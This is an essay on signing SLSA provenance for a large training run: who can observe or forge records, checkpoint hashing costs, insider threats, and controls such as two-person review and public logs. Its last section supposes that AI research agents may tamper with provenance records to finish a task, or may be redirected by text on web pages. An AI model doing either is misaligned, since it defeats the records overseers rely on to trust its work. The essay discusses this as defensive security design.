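Each place has a different view of the example job, and no signer can see everything that the provenance should contain.

| Place | What it observes directly | What it has to take on trust | Is the key out of the researcher's reach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the job | Settings, data order and weights in memory | Little, but the researcher can change what it reports | No |
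| Node agent | The image, the processes it starts, and files on its own node | Events inside the processes and on the other 63 nodes | Only while the container holds |
| Scheduler or pipeline controller | The request, the allocated nodes, restarts and times | Checkpoint digests, and the code unless it fetched the code itself | Yes, on a separate machine |
| Checkpoint store | The files it receives, when they arrive and which account wrote them | How anyone produced the files | Yes, if tenants have no administrative access |

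The node agent is better suited to hashing files than to signing for the run. It can hash a checkpoint soon after the job writes it, which leaves little time for someone to swap the file. But if all 64 agents could sign for the whole run, an attacker would need to take over only one of them. Each agent should instead have an identity that only lets it report its own files to a central signer.

Fast storage can also keep the agent from hashing checkpoints as they are written. Gan and Ghodsi describe NVIDIA's GPUDirect Storage, which moves data between storage and GPU memory without passing it through the CPU. If the example job saved its checkpoints this way, an agent running on the CPU would have to read the files back before hashing them, and someone could change a file in that short interval.

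The store's records are the best evidence of which bytes arrived, but a signature from the store would be only an integrity claim. Workload identity can connect those bytes to the run. If the job's temporary credential allows writing to one folder, and no other account can write there, the store's log shows that the files came from the job. The researcher could still use the job to copy in weights from elsewhere, a risk SLSA accepts for any build output.

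The scheduler or pipeline controller, together with a signing service on a separate machine, is the best of the four sources for the signature. It already has the request, the times and the nodes, but it still has to fetch or hash the code. The tenant may supply the output digests that the scheduler or controller can't observe.

### Signing the example checkpoint

Each node's share of the example checkpoint is 20 GB. Gan and Ghodsi report that hashing GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, took up to 26 seconds on a CPU. If each parameter takes 4 bytes, that model is about 6.4 GB, so the slowest method hashed roughly 0.25 GB per second. At that rate, one program would need about 80 seconds to hash a node's 20 GB. Eight programs in parallel would need about 10 seconds, if the CPU and storage could keep up.

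If the job saved a checkpoint every three hours, it would save 320 in 40 days. Even if training stopped while the nodes hashed each one, the total delay would be about 53 minutes. The company could therefore sign every checkpoint, including those that an investigator might later want, without delaying training much.

A signing process for this job could work as follows:

1. At submission, the control plane fetches the code and configuration, records their digests and mounts them read-only on all 64 nodes.
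2. After each save, the node agents hash their files and send the names, sizes and digests to the controller. Each agent uses its own identity.
3. The controller checks that it has 512 entries, one for each process from 0 to 511, and that they came from nodes the scheduler had allocated.
4. It sorts the entries into a fixed order, writes them to a manifest and hashes the manifest. CoSAI recommends a single digest of this kind so that other documents, such as SLSA provenance, can refer to the whole model.
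5. The signing service fills in the remaining fields from the scheduler's records, requests a certificate and signs the statement.

The statement below is a shortened example with invented names and digests, and it leaves out the fields that identify the format. It assumes the code comes from version control instead of the researcher's directory on the shared filesystem. SLSA recommends this arrangement because a verifier can check a repository and a tag more easily than a long list of commands that changes with every build.

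```json
{
  "subject": [{
    "name": "final-checkpoint/manifest",
    "digest": {"sha256": "4c1f..."}
  }],
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "urn:example:pretraining:v1",
      "externalParameters": {
        "repository": "models/pretrain",
        "ref": "refs/tags/run-7",
        "config": "configs/base.yaml",
        "dataset": "approved-text-v3",
        "nodes": 64
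      },
      "resolvedDependencies": [
        {"name": "code", "digest": {"gitCommit": "91be..."}},
        {"name": "image", "digest": {"sha256": "07da..."}},
        {"name": "dataset-manifest", "digest": {"sha256": "e35a..."}}
      ]
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": {"id": "urn:example:gpu-cluster:no-shell"},
      "metadata": {"invocationId": "cluster-a/48213"}
    }
  }
}
```

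The signature covers the whole statement, but the fields rest on different evidence:

| Field | Who supplies the value | What the signature adds |
|---|---|---|
| `subject` | Node agents hash the files, and the controller combines the digests | The controller received these digests from the job's nodes |
| `buildType` | The infrastructure team, in the signer's configuration | The platform used this template |
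| `externalParameters` | The researcher | The researcher requested these values, which may still be unsafe |
| `resolvedDependencies` | The control plane, when it fetches the code, image and dataset manifest | The platform supplied these versions, though the code may not have used all of them |
| `builder.id` | The infrastructure team, in the signer's configuration | The signer claims to act for this platform |
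| `invocationId` | The scheduler | The record belongs to this run |

The dataset entry needs the most caution. Its digest covers only a list of files and their hashes, so the platform would still have to hash each data file as the nodes read it and compare the result with the list.

The signer's claim in `builder.id` is useful only if a verifier accepts it. SLSA has each verifier keep a list of the highest Build Level it trusts for each pair of signer identity and `builder.id`. In the example, the signer's entry would include its issuer address, namespace and account. If the pair is missing from the list, the verifier treats the model as Build Level 1, however well the company has protected its signer.

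## How trust divides among provider, infrastructure team and researchers

A verifier who adds a signer to their list of trusted signers has to trust the admins who run the platform behind it, but can check tenants' choices against the provenance. How a company divides people into admins and tenants therefore determines whose dishonesty the provenance could reveal.

### Three adversaries and the people in a lab

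Under SLSA, anyone assessing a build platform should consider three kinds of adversary. This table shows who would fill each role in the example company, and each adversary has all the abilities of the one above it.

| Adversary | Abilities | People at the example company |
|---|---|---|
| Project contributor | Start builds, run any code inside them, read and fork the source code of the build under attack | Any researcher, intern or contractor with a cluster account |
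| Project maintainer | Change that build's source code and configuration, start new builds under its identity | The researcher who submitted the job, and teammates who can write to its code directory |
| Build platform administrator | Run code anywhere on the platform, change network traffic, use the signing key, log in to build environments | Infrastructure engineers, whoever runs the signing service, and provider staff with access to the machines |

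A person's role depends on their access, not their job title. A researcher with root access to the GPU nodes is an administrator. In a small lab, the same engineer may write training code and run Slurm. SLSA requires the control plane to be outside the tenant's control, so the cluster has no control plane in SLSA's sense when that engineer submits a job. Giving the engineer two accounts would not help. The lab could bar administrators from submitting any job whose provenance matters, or have someone else run the signing service and keep the records it reads.

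SLSA's Build Levels protect against tenants much better than against administrators. SLSA's catalogue of threats includes two almost identical attacks in which someone logs in to a build environment over SSH and alters a build in progress. Build Level 3 covers the case where the attacker owns the project, because the provenance must list the session as an external parameter and the verifier will reject it. No Build Level covers the same attack by an on-call engineer for the platform. SLSA's guidance is that consumers should reject the platform's provenance unless they trust its controls on administrators, such as two-person approval and audit logs.

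SLSA's advice on checking provenance assumes an adversary who can start a build and publish the result but cannot write to the source repository. The researcher in the example can write to it, so the verifier needs evidence about the code as well as its location. SLSA's Source Track covers this, and its Level 4 requires two trusted people to agree to every change on a protected branch.

### Four ways to run the example job

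If the company runs the job on its own Slurm cluster, the researcher can alter it through the shared files, and the infrastructure team can alter anything. Giving the signing key to a separate security team would stop an infrastructure engineer from signing a false statement, but the engineer could still edit the scheduler's database, and the signing service would sign the false entry with the genuine key. The company would therefore also have to copy Slurm's records to a log that the infrastructure team cannot edit. That log would have to cover administrator logins too, because an engineer with root access could change the files or memory of a running job without creating any entry in Slurm.

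When a lab rents a Kubernetes cluster, the build platform includes the provider's staff as well as the lab's own cluster administrators. The administrators can still change pods and admission rules, and can run a program under the signer's service account. The provider's staff can reach the physical machines. If the provider also operates the API server, someone there with access to its token-signing key could issue a token in the signer's name. One benefit is that the provider may keep records of machines and requests that the lab's administrators can't edit, which would give the lab independent evidence.

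On a managed training service, the lab's administrators are tenants. They and the researcher can choose the inputs and, where the service allows it, open a shell, but only the provider's staff can change the control plane. If the provider signed the provenance, the lab's staff could not forge it without help from someone at the provider, even if they all conspired. Neither Amazon nor Google documents such a signature for training jobs, so a lab today would have to run its own signer and lose this protection.

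A developer that owns its cloud, as Google does, employs the researchers, the infrastructure team and the provider's staff. It can separate their duties strictly, but senior management has authority over all three groups.

| Arrangement | Who can alter the job | Who can reach the signing key | Who could falsify the record unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own Slurm cluster | Researcher, infrastructure team, storage administrators | Whoever runs the signing service | One infrastructure engineer, if the same team keeps the logs |
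| Rented Kubernetes cluster run by the lab | Researcher, lab's cluster administrators, provider staff | Lab's cluster administrators; possibly provider staff, through the token | One lab administrator who controls the logs; possibly one provider employee |
| Managed training service that signs | Researcher and lab's account administrators, within the service's options; provider staff | Provider staff | Provider staff; the lab only with their help |
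| Developer that owns its cloud | Researcher, platform engineers | The company's signing team | As many employees as its internal controls require |

These entries are based on the access each arrangement normally gives people, so they would differ for a lab with unusually good or poor controls. They also leave out attested hardware, which Atlas uses because it treats the provider as untrusted.

### Google's controls on its own staff

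Google has published the most detailed account of a company restricting its own engineers. Its cluster manager, Borg, runs its production software, and a system called Binary Authorization for Borg lets only authorised programs run there. Chaudhuri and colleagues explain that Google built the system to guard against insiders. Members of a team know and trust one another, but the chance that someone will tamper with code or data grows as the organisation does. An outsider who takes over an employee's workstation also gains that employee's privileges. The system is meant to stop any one person from making an unapproved change to production code.

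Google's policies require that several people have reviewed the code and that an approved, hardened build system produced the program. The build system must also capture metadata that identifies all the source code, in a way that reveals tampering. The policies also prevent one person from changing the configuration of a job that hosts a software service. The example job would benefit from such a rule because a single researcher can change its configuration file, but Chaudhuri and colleagues describe the rule for services and do not say that it covers training jobs. Google published the approach as SLSA in 2021, which helps explain why SLSA deals so well with one dishonest employee.

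In 2024, Google was adopting SLSA's format for models. The signed record ties a model to the service account that trained it. Google intended to check all its models against the expected signing keys to detect an insider who overwrote the weights.

Chaudhuri and colleagues do not say which component issues this record for a training run. They were exploring whether to draw some of its contents from Google's data-access logs, so as not to rely only on "AI platforms" for the full list of inputs. This suggests that the training platform issues the record and that storage logs would supplement it. They describe three ways to collect the information, which correspond to different candidates for the build platform:

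- **Logging in data and checkpoint libraries.** This resembles the framework's position. Its weakness is coverage, because a job can read or write files in other ways.
- **Harvesting infrastructure logs.** These logs record every file access, but it is often hard to work out which model or dataset an access belongs to.
- **Running the job in a sandbox.** The job declares its inputs and outputs, and the sandbox records them and blocks everything else. The company has to require every workflow to use it.

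The paper calls the sandbox the ideal, but it also says that fully sandboxing training seems difficult and costly. It leaves open how to protect a training record from tampering before the platform signs it, and whether the record should name a dataset or commit to each example in it.

These gaps limit what the link to a service account can prove. If the training code can act as that account and request a signature, the record is still the tenant's own claim. Chaudhuri and colleagues recognise the general problem and write that the provenance generator must run in an environment that the person who starts the build does not control. They conclude that developers outside Google need reusable training programs that support GPUs and similar processors to meet this requirement. Their claim that Binary Authorization for Borg and SLSA address nearly every risk in the paper is convincing for changes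 made after training, but less so for changes made during training, given the questions they leave open.

Later accounts add little about the issuer. Chuvakin (2025), in *Same same but also different*, summarises the white paper for security managers and describes no new mechanism. He repeats that training often consists of improvised steps that no central configuration records. In OpenSSF's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* (2025), Mihai Maruseac, who co-wrote the white paper, described a design that signs a model by default when a developer publishes it to a hub from the training pipeline. The signature would protect the model once it is signed.

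### Different verifiers, different answers

An internal release gate can accept the company's own platform. SLSA describes use within one organisation as the easiest case, because nobody has to transfer trust to another organisation. The gate exists to catch careless or dishonest researchers and stolen accounts, and the infrastructure team helps it do so. If the Slurm cluster met the isolation and signing requirements, the gate could reasonably treat it as Level 3.

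A customer who buys the model has less reason to believe that team. SLSA does not directly protect against a producer who intends harm, and by its own account it has no solution for closed-source software. It suggests relying on an active community of users who can inspect the source, or on the producer's legal and reputational incentives to behave well, and treats the decision to trust a producer as a matter of judgement. Most customers of a closed model can rely only on the producer's incentives.

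If a regulator is asking whether the company itself broke a rule, the forger would be the company, which employs the administrators and controls the signing key. Level 3 makes forgery very hard for tenants, but a compliant Level 3 platform could still produce false provenance on its owner's instructions. Of the four arrangements, only the managed service that signs its own records would prevent the company from doing this alone.

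Chaudhuri and colleagues apply the same distinction to third-party models, and advise Google and others to treat the publishers of those models as untrusted. Google's customers could reasonably treat Google the same way. At the OpenSSF talk, Marcela Melara of Intel, who also worked on Atlas, said that people who ask whether to trust a model are really asking several questions, including whether a producer can demonstrate that it ran the pipeline its customer expected.

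The verifier also has to decide who defines "expected". SLSA describes three options:

- **Trust on first use.** The verifier accepts the first version and looks for changes in later ones. This works poorly for pretraining, because each run may have new code, new data and a different number of nodes.
- **Expectations from the producer.** The company tells the verifier what good provenance looks like. A dishonest company could simply add the extra data file to the approved list.
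- **Expectations in the source repository.** The repository defines all the parameters. The company controls the repository, so a regulator would have the same difficulty.

A regulator needs some expectations of its own, such as a limit on computing power or a list of prohibited datasets. Even an internal gate has to protect its expectations, and SLSA recommends two-party review for changes to them. Otherwise, an administrator who could not forge the provenance could still change which builds the verifier accepts.

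### Ways to rely less on administrators

Two-person control of the platform is the easiest way to strengthen an internal gate. A second engineer would approve each change to the scheduler's scripts, the admission rules, the signing service and the verifier's list. If ten engineers have administrative access and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of trying to tamper with the run, the chance that at least one tries is about 1%. If tampering needs two of them and they decide independently, the chance that at least two try is about 0.0045%. Requiring a third would reduce this already tiny risk further, but would delay every urgent repair.

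The weak point of two-person control is its assumption that the two people act independently. Two friends may agree to cooperate, and an instruction from management could reach all ten engineers at once. SLSA does not address reviewers who approve changes without reading them or collusion between two trusted people. It suggests making the process harder by requiring more reviewers or more senior ones, but warns of diminishing returns. Two-person control therefore protects the company much better than it protects a regulator investigating the company.

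An outsider also has no standard way to tell whether the control exists. According to SLSA's *Future directions*, a Platform Operations track could one day cover the approval, logging and auditing of access to infrastructure, secrets and debugging tools. Until then, a verifier has to ask questions such as those in SLSA's assessment, which include how many employees have privileged access and how the platform detects abuse. A company may answer these questions itself.

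If the cluster is rented, the provider could sign a second statement about what it can observe, such as that the company in the example used 64 machines for 40 days. To hide a larger run on the provider's machines from a regulator, the company would then need the provider's help. The provider would know little about the code and data, so its signature would not expose the extra data file. The statement would also be less trustworthy if the provider owned part of the company, and a developer that owns its cloud has no separate provider to sign one.

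Repeating the build on an independent platform would provide stronger evidence. SLSA accepts this as a way to meet its requirements but notes that it is often impractical for closed-source software, because the owner would have to share the source. For the example job, a repeat would also double the compute needed and might not produce identical weights.

A public log would stop the company from quietly showing different records to different people. For example, the company might give a regulator provenance that lists only the approved data and give a customer another version for the same checkpoint. If both verifiers accepted only logged records, anyone who searched the log for the checkpoint's digest would find two. The log wouldn't reveal a false record that the company gave to everyone, because it would contain a single, consistent entry. Someone also has to check the log. SLSA describes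 monitors, which are services that check provenance and publish the results, and notes that detection achieves little unless somebody acts on it. To protect confidential details, the company could log only a digest of each record and show the full text to people who need it.

The remaining remedy is to have another organisation run the training platform, which is how AIBoMGen is meant to be run. Control of the record would then pass from the company's administrators to the other organisation's. This helps only if that organisation is independent and protects its own platform well. The other organisation would also handle the training data and the weights, which many developers would refuse to hand over for their most valuable models.

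A less intrusive option is an outside auditor. SLSA suggests that customers can require certification by a trusted third party in their contracts. An auditor could assess the company's platform, check the full provenance in confidence and issue a verification summary attestation, SLSA's term for a signed statement that an artifact passed a named policy at a stated level. The customer would see the result without seeing the dataset list, but would have to accept summaries only from that auditor. The auditor would have to return regularly because access rights change, and an annual visit would probably miss an administrator who altered one job for an hour.

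For the example company, two-person control and a log outside the infrastructure team's control would be enough for internal releases. If customers or regulators also relied on the record, the company would need a signature or an assessment from someone it does not employ.

### AI agents as tenants

Many labs have trusted the colleagues who submit training jobs. That trust is harder to justify when AI agents submit jobs too. Google restricted its engineers because the risk of a bad actor grows with the size of the organisation, and agents can increase the number of submitters far faster than hiring does.

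A research agent does not fit the trusted roles in SLSA's Source Track. A trusted person must be human. A trusted robot is automation that the organisation has authorised for defined contexts, and no single person may be able to influence its identity or code. SLSA's examples are bots that move code between repositories or update dependencies. A research agent acts on one researcher's instructions, and text it reads on a web page may also change what it does, so it is safer to treat the agent as a project contributor, the adversary who can run any code inside its own builds.

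Build Level 2 works partly by deterrence, because an employee who forges provenance may be fired or prosecuted. An agent faces neither consequence, and may tamper with a record because that is the easiest way to finish its task. A lab that lets agents submit important jobs should therefore aim for Level 3, which relies on technical barriers that apply to both people and programs.

Agents also complicate the two-reviewer rule. SLSA warns that one person may control several accounts, such as a personal account and a bot that can review code. A researcher who directs such an agent could approve their own change. SLSA's remedies are to bar bots from contributing or reviewing, or to require more human reviews. A lab that depends on agents to write code is unlikely to bar them from contributing, so it should ignore their approvals and require two people.

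A lab with many agents could not apply that rule to every job. If a lab ran 30,000 agents and each submitted one job a day, two ten-minute reviews per job would occupy 1,250 people for a full eight-hour day. Human review has to concentrate on the few runs that produce models for release. Exploratory jobs can go without it if the platform isolates them and prevents their credentials from writing to release checkpoints or starting jobs under the release project's identity.

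Each agent should have its own identity, which the control plane records along with the person responsible for it. If agents use the researcher's account, the provenance will list the researcher for every job, and an investigator won't be able to tell which jobs the researcher knew about. Separate identities also let the company withdraw one agent's access without stopping the researcher's other work.

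Some agents may need to be classed as administrators. If the infrastructure team gives an agent root access to repair failed nodes at night, that agent can alter any job on those nodes. An assessor who asks how many employees have privileged access would miss the agent. The company should list such agents in the documentation behind its `builder.id` and require a person to approve their changes to the control plane.
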